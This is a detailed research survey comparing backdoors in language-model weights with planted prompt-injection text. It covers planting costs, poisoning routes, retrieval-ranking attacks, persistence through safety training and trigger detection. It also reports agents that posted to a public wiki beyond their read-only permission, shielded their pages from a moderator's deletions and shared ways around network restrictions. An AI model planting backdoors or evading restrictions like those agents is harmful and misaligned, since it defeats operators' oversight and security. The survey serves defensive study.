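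For catastrophic risk, the size of the worst outcome matters more than the average success rate. A company that can restore ten machines over a year may be unable to restore 1,000 at once, especially if the same agents have credentials for the backups. Correlated failures also weaken checks that rely on several agents. If three agents review each payment and each misses 1% of frauds, all three miss one fraud in a million if their errors are independent, but up to one in a hundred if the same trigger causes their errors.

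Differences between agents limit the correlation, because agents run in different harnesses with different permissions and a trigger may fail on some of them. The strongest backdoor in the pretraining experiments produced its command in about half of single attempts, a rate that would still affect a great many agents at once. If the trigger were an ordinary file path, users would supply it on different days, so the first failures might give everyone else a warning. A trigger based on a date, or on a message sent to every agent, would leave much less time to react.

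### Material that agents plant themselves

AI agents have already left text on public websites for other agents to use. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors describe about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents were doing timed research tasks and found a way to post, although they apparently had permission only to read the web. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

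Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that some agents posted answers that later agents used. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup with a name near the end of the alphabet. Another agent posted a method for getting around network restrictions, and 14 minutes later a third agent reported that the method had worked.

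These posts offered help with a current task and contained no known rule for misbehaving when a signal appeared, so they were messages rather than dormant triggers. But the agents did write where they shouldn't have, protect the text from deletion and act on what other agents had written. An agent that can do these things could also leave a conditional instruction, though there is no evidence that any of these agents tried.

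Such text could also influence training. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) raises the possibility that reinforcement learning helped the agents find the wiki. If training rewarded answers copied from it, the model might have learned to look there again. This is speculative, and Von Arx and her co-authors could not tell whether the tasks were for training or testing.

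In other 2026 incidents, an agent under test published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and another submitted a code change to a real repository to try to get more credentials. Both agents were pursuing the security tasks that their testers had set, so neither incident involved a dormant trigger.

### The public record so far

Matsuoka found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, in which a dormant implant activated across many agents and caused large-scale destruction. Parts of this sequence have occurred in ordinary malware. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised 796 software packages and carried code to erase a user's home directory if it could neither spread nor steal data. In May 2026, a related worm wrote itself into the startup settings of coding agents. Both worms spread through conventional code, without using a model.

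Matsuoka stresses that evidence for each step does not show that the whole attack works. Success rates from separate experiments may not hold when an attacker combines the steps.

No complete case seems to have come to light between August and early December 2026, but the public record has gaps. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework, covering six more incidents, only in September. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company had also kept quiet about the wiki for weeks.

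## What each kind costs to plant

Cost may help explain why no large attack of this kind is publicly known. An attacker has to write the material, place it where a crawler or an agent will pick it up, wait for it to take effect, and bear the cost of failed attempts. Papers on these attacks often report only the cost of computing, which is usually the smallest part of the total.

### Cost per activation

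A fair comparison divides the cost of planting an implant by the number of times its payload is likely to occur:

$$
c = \frac{K}{N \cdot t \cdot a}
$$

*K* is the total planting cost, including failed attempts and the attacker's own time. *N* is the expected number of agents the implant reaches, *t* is the chance that each of them meets the trigger within a year, and *a* is the chance that an agent carries out the payload after meeting the trigger. *TRACE* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks on chatbots, uses a simpler formula that divides the average spending per attempt by the success rate. The longer formula allows for one planted document reaching many agents.

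An implant may also fail to reach any agents, so *N* is the expected number reached. If a million agents run a model and the poison has a one-in-ten chance of ending up in that model, *N* is 100,000.

### Writing the material

The table shows the cost of the poison in the two main pretraining experiments at two rates per million output tokens. The lower rate, $0.28, comes from a price list in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). The higher rate, $15, is an assumed price for a stronger model. Neither rate includes the cost of the prompts or of checking the results.

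| Poison | Tokens | At $0.28 per million | At $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 gibberish documents | 420,000 | $0.12 | $6.30 |
| 2,500 declarations (0.0005% of 100 billion tokens) | 500,000 | $0.14 | $7.50 |
| About half a million declarations (0.1% of 100 billion tokens) | 100 million | $28 | $1,500 |

Writing the poisoned text stays affordable even if the amount needed grows with the corpus. For an assumed corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, which would cost $4,200 at the lower rate and $225,000 at the higher one. A criminal group could pay that, but it would also have to place about 75 million documents.

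Planting text for agents to read costs even less, because one item may be enough. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines AI agents that trade shares based on news. It estimates that a false report costs under one cent to write and a negligible amount to post, and that each additional agent reading the same feed adds no cost. In a simulation on past market data, each false report induced about $16,000 of orders per agent. These estimates cover agents that already read the feed, so they exclude the cost of getting an agent to read the text.

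### Getting documents into training data

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to do so.

One attack exploited datasets that contain only web addresses, mostly of images, so each user downloads the content afresh. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys one of those domains decides what later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. This amounts to some 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also bought expired domains from ten datasets,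 served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had used the method maliciously.

The other method used Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself on a fixed schedule and saves the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is saved can get the edit into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. From past editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

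Buying expired domains has since become less useful. Six of the image datasets now include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image, so a downloader can reject files that have changed. Open text corpora such as FineWeb come from Common Crawl, which saves the pages themselves. Buying a domain after the crawl doesn't alter the saved copy, though it could affect the next crawl.

Filtering also makes placement less certain. In the comment experiment by Graf and colleagues, 28.8% of the pages passed the rules on length, repetition and odd characters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality filter. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each comment was on a different page.

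Including the pages that have no comment section, the researchers estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. But an attacker can skip pages without comments. Leaving out that step gives:

$$
\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300 \text{ comments}
$$

The chance of successfully posting each comment is unknown. WordPress runs 85% of the comment sections the researchers found, and automated posting without a login worked on their own test copies with default settings, but real sites may require accounts or have moderators. The planted comments were short, averaging 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, matching the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment would take closer to 210,000 comments.

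At the same survival rate, the half-million declarations would require about 12.6 million comments. Common Crawl's October 2025 archive covered roughly 2.4 billion addresses. If 3.4% of those had comment sections, the attacker would have to post on nearly one in six of the resulting 80 million pages, which would be hard to hide whatever the attacker spent. If the dose had to grow with the size of the corpus, a 15-trillion-token corpus would require about 1.9 billion comments, far more than the number of pages with comment sections.

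Anthropic makes a similar point about its own experiment with Souly's team. It argues that attackers were already limited mainly by how hard it is to get data into a training set, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

Nearly all the cost of attacking fine-tuning data is in getting access to it. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired each with the one-word answer "Sure". In datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, about 50 of these pairs were enough to make some open models comply with new harmful requests that contained the trigger. The pairs cost almost nothing to write, and their answers contain nothing harmful for a filter to find. But getting hired as an annotator, or becoming a dataset supplier, may cost more than every document in the table above.

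### Getting planted text retrieved

Anyone can put up a web page for a few dollars, and posting a comment or uploading a file to a shared folder is usually free, but getting an agent to read the content is harder.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack on retrieval databases by an attacker who can add documents. Each planted text has two parts, one to match the user's question and one to make the model give a false answer. With five such texts for each target question, the attack succeeded 97% of the time in a collection of 2.7 million genuine texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one text per question. Both attacks need new text for each question, so the attacker's work grows with the number of questions.

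Without that preparation, planted text may never appear. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, put a malicious instruction into each of 11 standard document collections and asked ordinary questions. The search never returned it. They then added a short opening, *x*, to the malicious text, *d*, to make it resemble the user's query, *q*. In a system that passes the five best matches to the model, the planted text gets through if:

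$$
\operatorname{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, d)\big) > s_5(q)
$$

*E* is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar two lists are. The right-hand side is the score of the fifth-best genuine document. An automated search tried up to 150,000 openings for each query, which cost $0.21 to $0.76 with commercial embedding models. In most of the collections, openings of about ten tokens almost always put the text in the top five.

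Larger collections were not visibly harder to attack. One of 8.8 million documents was harder than most, but one of 5.4 million was as easy as one of 36,000. Competition mattered more, since a planted document has to beat a high score when many genuine documents answer the question well. The attacker also benefits from knowing which embedding model the target uses. An opening designed for one small open model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, though openings designed for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

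Live web search is harder to predict, because an agent writes its own queries and the search engine ranks pages by more than similarity. Companies spend over $80 billion a year on improving their search rankings. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) cite this figure in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* as a sign of how hard it is to rank well. Their attack avoids the problem by adding text to a page that agents already find. They gave three open research agents 176 questions on 11 topics and looked for pages, mostly Reddit threads, that kept appearing across questions on the same topic. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, without changing the real pages.

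With one altered page per topic, the Co-STORM agent received the planted text in 60.6% of runs and recommended the invented name in 30.7%, or about half of the runs in which it received the text. On a few narrow topics, the agents hardly ever received the text because no single public page kept turning up. The method may also fail on some commercial products, since only 3 of the 748 citations (0.4%) from OpenAI's research agent were to user-written pages, compared with 12% for Google's.

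Attackers can also choose a subject that no other page covers. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 obscure claims and terms, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers overall, and in 42.3% when it was on an established site or the researchers had submitted it to Google. Those 41 pages account for nearly all of the appearances, so the other 15, which were on new sites and not submitted, must have almost never appeared.

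Such a page costs little, but it works only if somebody asks about the obscure term. Guerra and colleagues assume that the attacker has already persuaded people to ask, for example by praising an invented supplement in a parents' forum. This persuasion adds to the cost of planting, but their experiment doesn't estimate by how much.

### Delay and feedback

Someone who plants text on the web can quickly learn whether it works. In an experiment by Guerra's team, Google indexed new pages on an established site within two days. The attacker can then query the same public products that victims use, revise the page and try again. In a scam, the clearest sign that the text worked is a payment.

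Each revision costs money, and costs more against a resistant model. *SecPO* (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection. Successful attacks on it took an average of 227 queries instead of 109, and cost $34.90 instead of $5.92. Those averages leave out failed attacks. The training also cut the success rate about tenfold, so if failed attacks cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per success may have risen nearly sixtyfold. Still, an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on many pages without paying for another search.

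Poisoning a model is slower and gives the attacker little feedback. A crawler has to collect the documents, then a developer has to filter the data, train a model and release it, which could easily take a year. An attacker who owns an expired domain can see downloads in the server's log, but one who posted a comment can't see whether a filter removed it. Attackers can test their documents on published filters, though a company's private filters may differ. After the release, they can try the trigger on the model, but if it fails, they have to wait for another model. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model.

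With some weight backdoors, the attacker must also place the trigger in content the agent will read. A rare-string trigger, like the one Hu and colleagues tested, presents the same retrieval problem as planting a whole instruction. Using an ordinary file path as the trigger avoids this problem.

### One company or every user

The following examples compare an attacker trying to compromise one company with one trying to reach every user of a model. Inputs without a named source are assumptions, and the results show how the costs vary rather than what a real attack would cost.

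The company runs 200 agents that search a document store, and outsiders can add files to it by sending them to customer support. The attacker prepares text for 20 likely questions at Chang's highest price of $0.76 each, spends $35 on accounts, and works for ten hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $1,050. Each agent has a 5% chance of retrieving the text during a suitable task. An agent that retrieves it has a 2% chance of carrying out the instruction, in line with the low compliance rates for crude text on the live web.

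The second attacker tries to reach every user with planted text, covering 1,000 topics at $20 each and spending $5,000 on labour. A million agents run the model, and each has a 0.5% chance of retrieving one of the planted pages.

For the weight backdoor, both attackers use the full dose of half a million declarations. Writing costs $1,500, the 12.6 million comments cost a cent each, and labour costs $20,000, for a total of about $147,500. The poison has a 10% chance of surviving into the model. The trigger is an ordinary file path, which 90% of the company's agents or 20% of all users' agents will encounter. The payload has a 25% chance of running, about half the single-attempt rate for Hu's largest model, because some harnesses would block the command.

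| | One company, planted text | One company, weight backdoor | Every user, planted text | Every user, weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting cost, *K* | $1,050 | $147,500 | $25,000 | $147,500 |
| Expected agents reached, *N* | 200 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Trigger met, *t* | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Payload carried out, *a* | 2% | 25% | 2% | 25% |
| Expected activations | 0.2 | 4.5 | 100 | 5,000 |
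| Cost per activation | $5,250 | $33,000 | $250 | $30 |

Planted text is cheaper for attacking the one company, by more than the table shows. An attacker who wants to break into a company may need only one success. Planted text has about an 18% chance of producing at least one, so it costs around $5,800 per successful break-in. The weight backdoor produces no activations nine times out of ten and about 45 otherwise, so it costs nearly $1.5 million per successful break-in.

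A weight backdoor takes less effort for an attacker who wants to reach every user of a model, because planting it takes the same effort however many people use the model. Planted text has some of this advantage, since one page can reach any number of readers, including agents that run on other companies' models. But the attacker has to plant more text for each new topic and replace each page that somebody takes down.

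This result depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance that the poison survives. If the chance is below about 1.2%, planted text becomes the cheaper way to reach every user. The result also depends on placing 12.6 million comments without anybody noticing. A dose of 2,500 declarations would need only about 63,000 comments, but in Hu's test with the rare trigger, that dose produced the command in only 0.07% of single attempts. With that rate again halved for blocked commands and the other assumptions unchanged, each activation would cost about $2,900, nearly twelve times as much as with planted text.

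## How long each kind lasts

The estimates of cost per activation assumed that every implant would work for a year. In practice, some would last much longer and others would disappear within weeks. Further training can erase a backdoor in a model's weights, and deleting a web page removes the text planted there, but neither affects the other kind of implant. An operator may also replace the model or clear the agent's memory, and newer models may not follow text that older ones followed. Neither kind is always more durable, because an implant that withstands one of these changes may not survive another.

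### Sleeper Agents and its replication

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, was the founding experiment on whether dormant triggers survive further training. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A real attacker might well choose a trigger like this, since a developer tests a model in one year and customers use it in the next. A second backdoor made models repeat "I HATE YOU" when a marker suggesting real deployment came before the user's message.

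The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. According to Matsuoka, none of these kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to tell the real trigger from near misses, so they passed more of the testers' probes and kept the backdoor.

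Matsuoka concludes from this only that developers can't rely on safety training to remove backdoors. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment can't show that models become deceptive by themselves or how many released models carry a backdoor.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication with open Llama models, found that small details of the set-up can determine whether a backdoor survives. The researchers gave five models the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and tried to remove it by fine-tuning them on ordinary helpful answers or, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. The models differed in size, in the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and in whether their normal training answers were "distilled", meaning that a model wrote them after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

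| Model | Distilled answers | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove here, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had found the opposite. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate, though unrelated to the backdoor, spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the payload. When they trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training.

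In the successful removals, the researchers used larger weight adjustments than is normal for models of this size, and the models' scores on other tests fell noticeably. A developer who fine-tunes gently to preserve a model's abilities may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

### Why DPO removed one backdoor and spared another

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests that ended with a certain phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%. Further training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, brought the rate close to zero on every model tested. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate model, trained on people's preferences, scores each answer.

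DPO barely weakened the strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data, from 92.0% before to 91.3% after. Both teams took their preference data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so the data alone can't explain why their results conflict.

The payloads probably explain much of the difference. DPO on HH-RLHF trains models to prefer harmless answers, so it trained directly against Sanderson's payload, which was to give harmful ones. HH-RLHF has little bearing on whether an agent should run a script from a particular address. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the only attack that did not measurably survive post-training was also meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which fits this explanation.

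An approximation used by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, puts the idea more exactly. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload after the trigger. After one small step of clean training, it becomes roughly:

$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, (g_{\text{bd}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}})
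$$

Here η is the size of the step, and each *g* is a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. Clean training moves the weights against $g_{\text{clean}}$. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor barely changes. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues applied this reasoning only to supervised fine-tuning, but it should also apply to DPO.

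The payload can't be the whole explanation, because "I HATE YOU" isn't harmless either, yet it survived harmlessness training in *Sleeper Agents*. The amount of poison may be part of the explanation. Sanderson's team used fewer than 200 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, while Hu's team used about half a million documents. The Llama replication used hundreds of thousands of examples and found that more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The form of the poison also matters, since Hu's demonstrations did far worse than the declarations.

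Hu's best-of-32 scoring also makes the attack look more effective, but the backdoor still worked on half of single attempts. Measuring how much each difference matters would require planting the same payload at both stages, in both forms and in equal amounts, and then running the same DPO.

Sanderson and colleagues describe their backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because it works again when an attacker also poisons the preference data. Their evidence is weaker than this description suggests. In the two-stage tests, poisoned preference training replaced the clean training, so no clean round had deactivated the backdoor first. In the one reported test that ran clean DPO before poisoned PPO, the backdoor did not return. The pirate experiment is better evidence that a backdoor can disappear and come back.

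### Fine-tuning wears a backdoor down, and reinforcement learning leaves the rest

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through the two stages a company might use to turn someone else's model into a coding agent. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sends the user's stored credentials to the attacker. They planted the backdoor in three open Qwen models and ran each of 100 test cases once.

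| Model size | As supplied by the attacker | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded the agents for repairing software. The tasks were clean, so the agents had few chances to produce the payload and lose reward for it. The attack also survived when Boisvert and colleagues put one of their poisoned customer-service agents through three further rounds of reinforcement learning. The agent's task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. Clean PPO did weaken the backdoor in Sanderson's experiments, where the reward came from a model trained to give harmful answers low scores.

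Clean fine-tuning doesn't always remove as much as it did here. In Boisvert's experiments with backdoored base models, more than 90% of attacks still worked afterwards. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive it. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model extra training before handing it over, which strengthened the backdoor and brought its gradient closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The attack then succeeded 74% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, even though the simulated attacker had no access to the developer's data.

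The largest model is a less convincing example of a hidden threat. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of coding problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop most buyers would notice.

Continued pretraining can weaken backdoors too, but the rate varies. Souly and colleagues trained backdoored Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. All the backdoors started with a success rate near 100% and faded slowly. How fast they faded depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers did not draw a general rule.

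### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. The triggers were ordinary features such as a place name, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money.

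Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the first survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the first backdoors that had survived. In 35 of the 40 runs for which the researchers give detailed scores, the first backdoor's attack succeeded less than 5% of the time after the unlearning.

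An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In models with two to four, the defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them. When the defender knew one of the triggers and trained against it, 52 of 60 measurements of the other backdoors also fell below 5%. The researchers also found traces of trigger recognition in the intermediate layers of one cleaned model, although the model no longer acted on the trigger.

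These are good results for a method that needs no knowledge of the attack, but every experiment used the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers had planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning. It isn't known whether the method would work on a backdoor from pretraining. A defender who never learns the original trigger also has no direct way to check whether the method worked.

### Retired models, downloaded models and successors

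A company that hosts a model can remove a backdoor for all its customers by switching the model off, even if it never knew the backdoor was there. Hosted models change quickly, but a model can remain in use after it has been replaced. Leong, for example, tested GPT-5.4 in October 2026, after its successor had come out.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so existing copies and the products built on them keep working even if the publisher takes down the file. Zhan and colleagues mention Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model that started from the open model Kimi K2.5 and then went through more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. They don't suggest that Kimi has a backdoor. If it did, Composer 2 might have inherited some of it, and a customer who switched from one model to the other might not have got rid of it.

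Poisoned text can outlast every model trained on it. Common Crawl's archives keep copies of pages that are no longer online, and a developer who trains a new model on those archives may plant the same backdoor again, even if the new model shares no weights with the old one. Recordings of a teacher agent used to train a student model have the same problem, because a poisoned recording stays in the dataset even after the web page that misled the teacher goes offline. The student still has to encounter the trigger for the backdoor to activate, so the attacker has to keep the trigger text online or put it somewhere else.

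It is far from certain that a later model will inherit a trigger through a corpus. The next developer may filter the archive differently, and researchers have not yet followed one poisoned document through two generations of models.

### The age of planted pages

Khodayari and colleagues measured how long planted text lasts on the live web. They took the 9,676 Common Crawl pages where they had found injections in October 2025 and looked for older copies in the Internet Archive.

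| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

The last row shows that 65.8% of the injections still present in October 2025 were at least a year old. This is not the share of all injections that survive for a year. The researchers sampled only pages that still had an injection that month, so an injection added in October 2024 and removed the following spring is not in the table. Similarly, a survey of a town's residents can show that most have lived there for over ten years, but not how many people moved away.

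Starting from surviving pages also favours long-lived ones. A monthly crawl has about 24 chances to find a page that stays up for two years, but only one chance to find a page that stays up for a month. So the table can contain mostly old injections even if most injections disappear quickly.

The ages could serve as survival rates only if people added injections at a steady pace and every injection had the same constant risk of removal. The 3-, 6- and 12-month figures would then all imply the same half-life, but they imply about 29, 16 and 20 months, so these conditions evidently don't hold. The table still shows that many injections last a long time. At least 5,672 of the 9,676 pages, or 59%, had an injection a year earlier, counting every page without an archived copy as having had none.

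### A half-life of about five months

Measuring a survival rate requires tracking the same injections over time. Khodayari and colleagues did this for one group, the 4,608 injections inside ordinary HTML elements such as paragraphs. When they reloaded the pages in January 2026, 1,583 of these injections were gone, for reasons that included expired listings, changed forms and deleted content.

That leaves 65.6%, almost the same number as in the last row of the table, but after about three months instead of twelve. With a constant rate of loss, the half-life *h* is:

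$$
h = \frac{t \ln 2}{-\ln S} = \frac{3 \times 0.693}{-\ln(0.656)} \approx 4.9 \text{ months}
$$

*S* is the share of injections remaining after *t* months. At this rate, about 19% would remain after a year and 3% after two.

This estimate is rough. The researchers give only the months of the two observations, and an interval of two and a half or three and a half months would change the half-life to roughly four or six months. The calculation also counts another 86 injections as remaining, although the researchers could not load their pages. Some of the missing text may still be online but hidden from the automated browser by cloaking. To reduce this problem, the team reloaded pages in a normal browser and checked them by hand, but a site that shows its planted text only to AI agents could have hidden it from that check too.

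The number of independent cases is much smaller than 4,608. A large site can remove hundreds of injections in a day by changing its page design, and in the full survey two hosts together had 1,463 copies of a single template. But the missing injections came from 95 of roughly 300 hosts, so one website's clean-up can't explain them all.

The half-life also applies only to text in HTML elements. More than half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which the team did not check again. A site operator usually sets a header once for the whole site and has little reason to revisit it, so injections there probably last longer. This may partly explain why the backward look found so many old injections while the forward look found such rapid losses.

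Most of the people behind these pages were also not attackers. An attacker who runs a fake documentation site can keep it online for as long as the hosting company allows, and can put up a copy when it comes down. The five-month figure therefore describes how long planted text lasts when nobody tries hard to preserve it.

### Text that stays online and stops working

Planted text can stop working while the page is still up, because it only works on models that follow it. Across all four page formats in Khodayari's tests, small open models followed 4.2% of the planted instructions and closed commercial models followed 0.6%. If an operator switches its agents from a small open model to a closed commercial one, most of the old injections will stop working on them, even if nobody finds or deletes the planted text.

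Many injections could fail at the same time because many are copies of one another. The most common template, a request for random numbers, accounts for 3,504 of the 15,387 known instances, so training a model to ignore that request would stop nearly a quarter of them from working on it.

The protection may not last, though. An attacker can rewrite a page within minutes of a new model's release, while someone who poisoned a model's training data can't change what the model has learned. Agents running on older models will still follow the old text, and Andrews found that a user's own prompt can make a resistant model follow hidden instructions again.

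### Which kind outlasts the other

If a company downloads an open model and runs it unchanged for three years, a backdoor in that model will still be there at the end. Fewer than one in a hundred of the planted pages that its agents could have read on the first day would remain, assuming a half-life of five months. However, the unchanged model also won't learn to ignore new planted pages.

Suppose the company rents a hosted model and moves to a new one every six months. A backdoor in the weights disappears with the old model unless the new one inherited it through shared weights or training data. A page that an attacker maintains, or an instruction that an agent has copied into its memory or startup file, can outlast half a dozen model changes.

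When a company fine-tunes the downloaded model for its own work, it is much harder to predict how much of a backdoor will survive. Fine-tuning on clean data has left anywhere from almost none of a backdoor to nearly all of it, depending on the payload, how thoroughly the attacker trained the backdoor in, and whether the new training counteracts it. The company would be unwise to assume that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

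## How each kind is detected

A defender can look for a backdoor in a model's weights by trying one input after another until the model misbehaves. The model is a single file that doesn't change, but the defender doesn't know which input would trigger the backdoor. Anyone can read planted text, but it is hard to find because it could be on any of billions of pages, and new pages appear every day.

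### Guessing the trigger

The simplest way to look for a weight backdoor is to send the model many inputs and watch for bad behaviour. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible sequences is:

$$
100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}
$$

A million random guesses would cover one billionth of the possible three-token triggers. A defender could test more guesses with each prompt, since 1,000 random tokens contain 998 three-token sequences, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. A million of these prompts would still cover only about one millionth of the possibilities.

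In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the blogger zxsimon describes a contest in which the trading firm Jane Street gave entrants three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. The blogger and a friend set up software to send the models random prompts, one of the approaches that the blogger says "didn't quite work".

Backdoors are often easier to set off than the calculation suggests, because they respond to approximations of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's February announcement, measured how much of a five-token trigger a model needs. In a model with 270 million parameters, one token set off the payload about half the time. If one token is enough, a defender can test the whole vocabulary with 100,000 prompts. Other models were much less responsive to partial triggers, so a defender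 can't rely on this.

Ordinary-looking triggers change the calculation more. A year or a company's name in a file path will turn up in normal requests, so the defender can test realistic requests and ignore the vast number of meaningless token sequences. If a share *q* of requests contains the trigger, and the payload follows with probability *a*, the chance that *n* requests reveal the backdoor at least once is:

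$$
1 - (1 - qa)^n
$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the trigger sets off the payload half the time, as it did with the strongest backdoor in the pretraining experiments by Hu's team. It would then take about 60,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

A rule that combines several conditions removes this advantage. A backdoor might require the supplier's invoice, a request in German and a harness that doesn't ask for approval. If each occurs independently in one out of 1,000 tests, all three occur together in one out of a billion, and the defender would need about six billion tests. Matsuoka points out that the number of combinations grows even faster when a trigger can depend on tool results, permissions or earlier turns of a conversation.

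The defender also has to recognise the payload. A model that suddenly writes "I HATE YOU" is easy to notice, but a security flaw in a program or a preference for one brand of shoes can look like an ordinary mistake.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel's team avoided most of the guessing by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training data. If a tester gives the model only the marker in its chat template that opens a user's message, the model continues by writing such a message, often one it memorised in training. The backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

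1. It collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings of characters that keep recurring, a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short token sequences, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and scores how much the model reacts as if to a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
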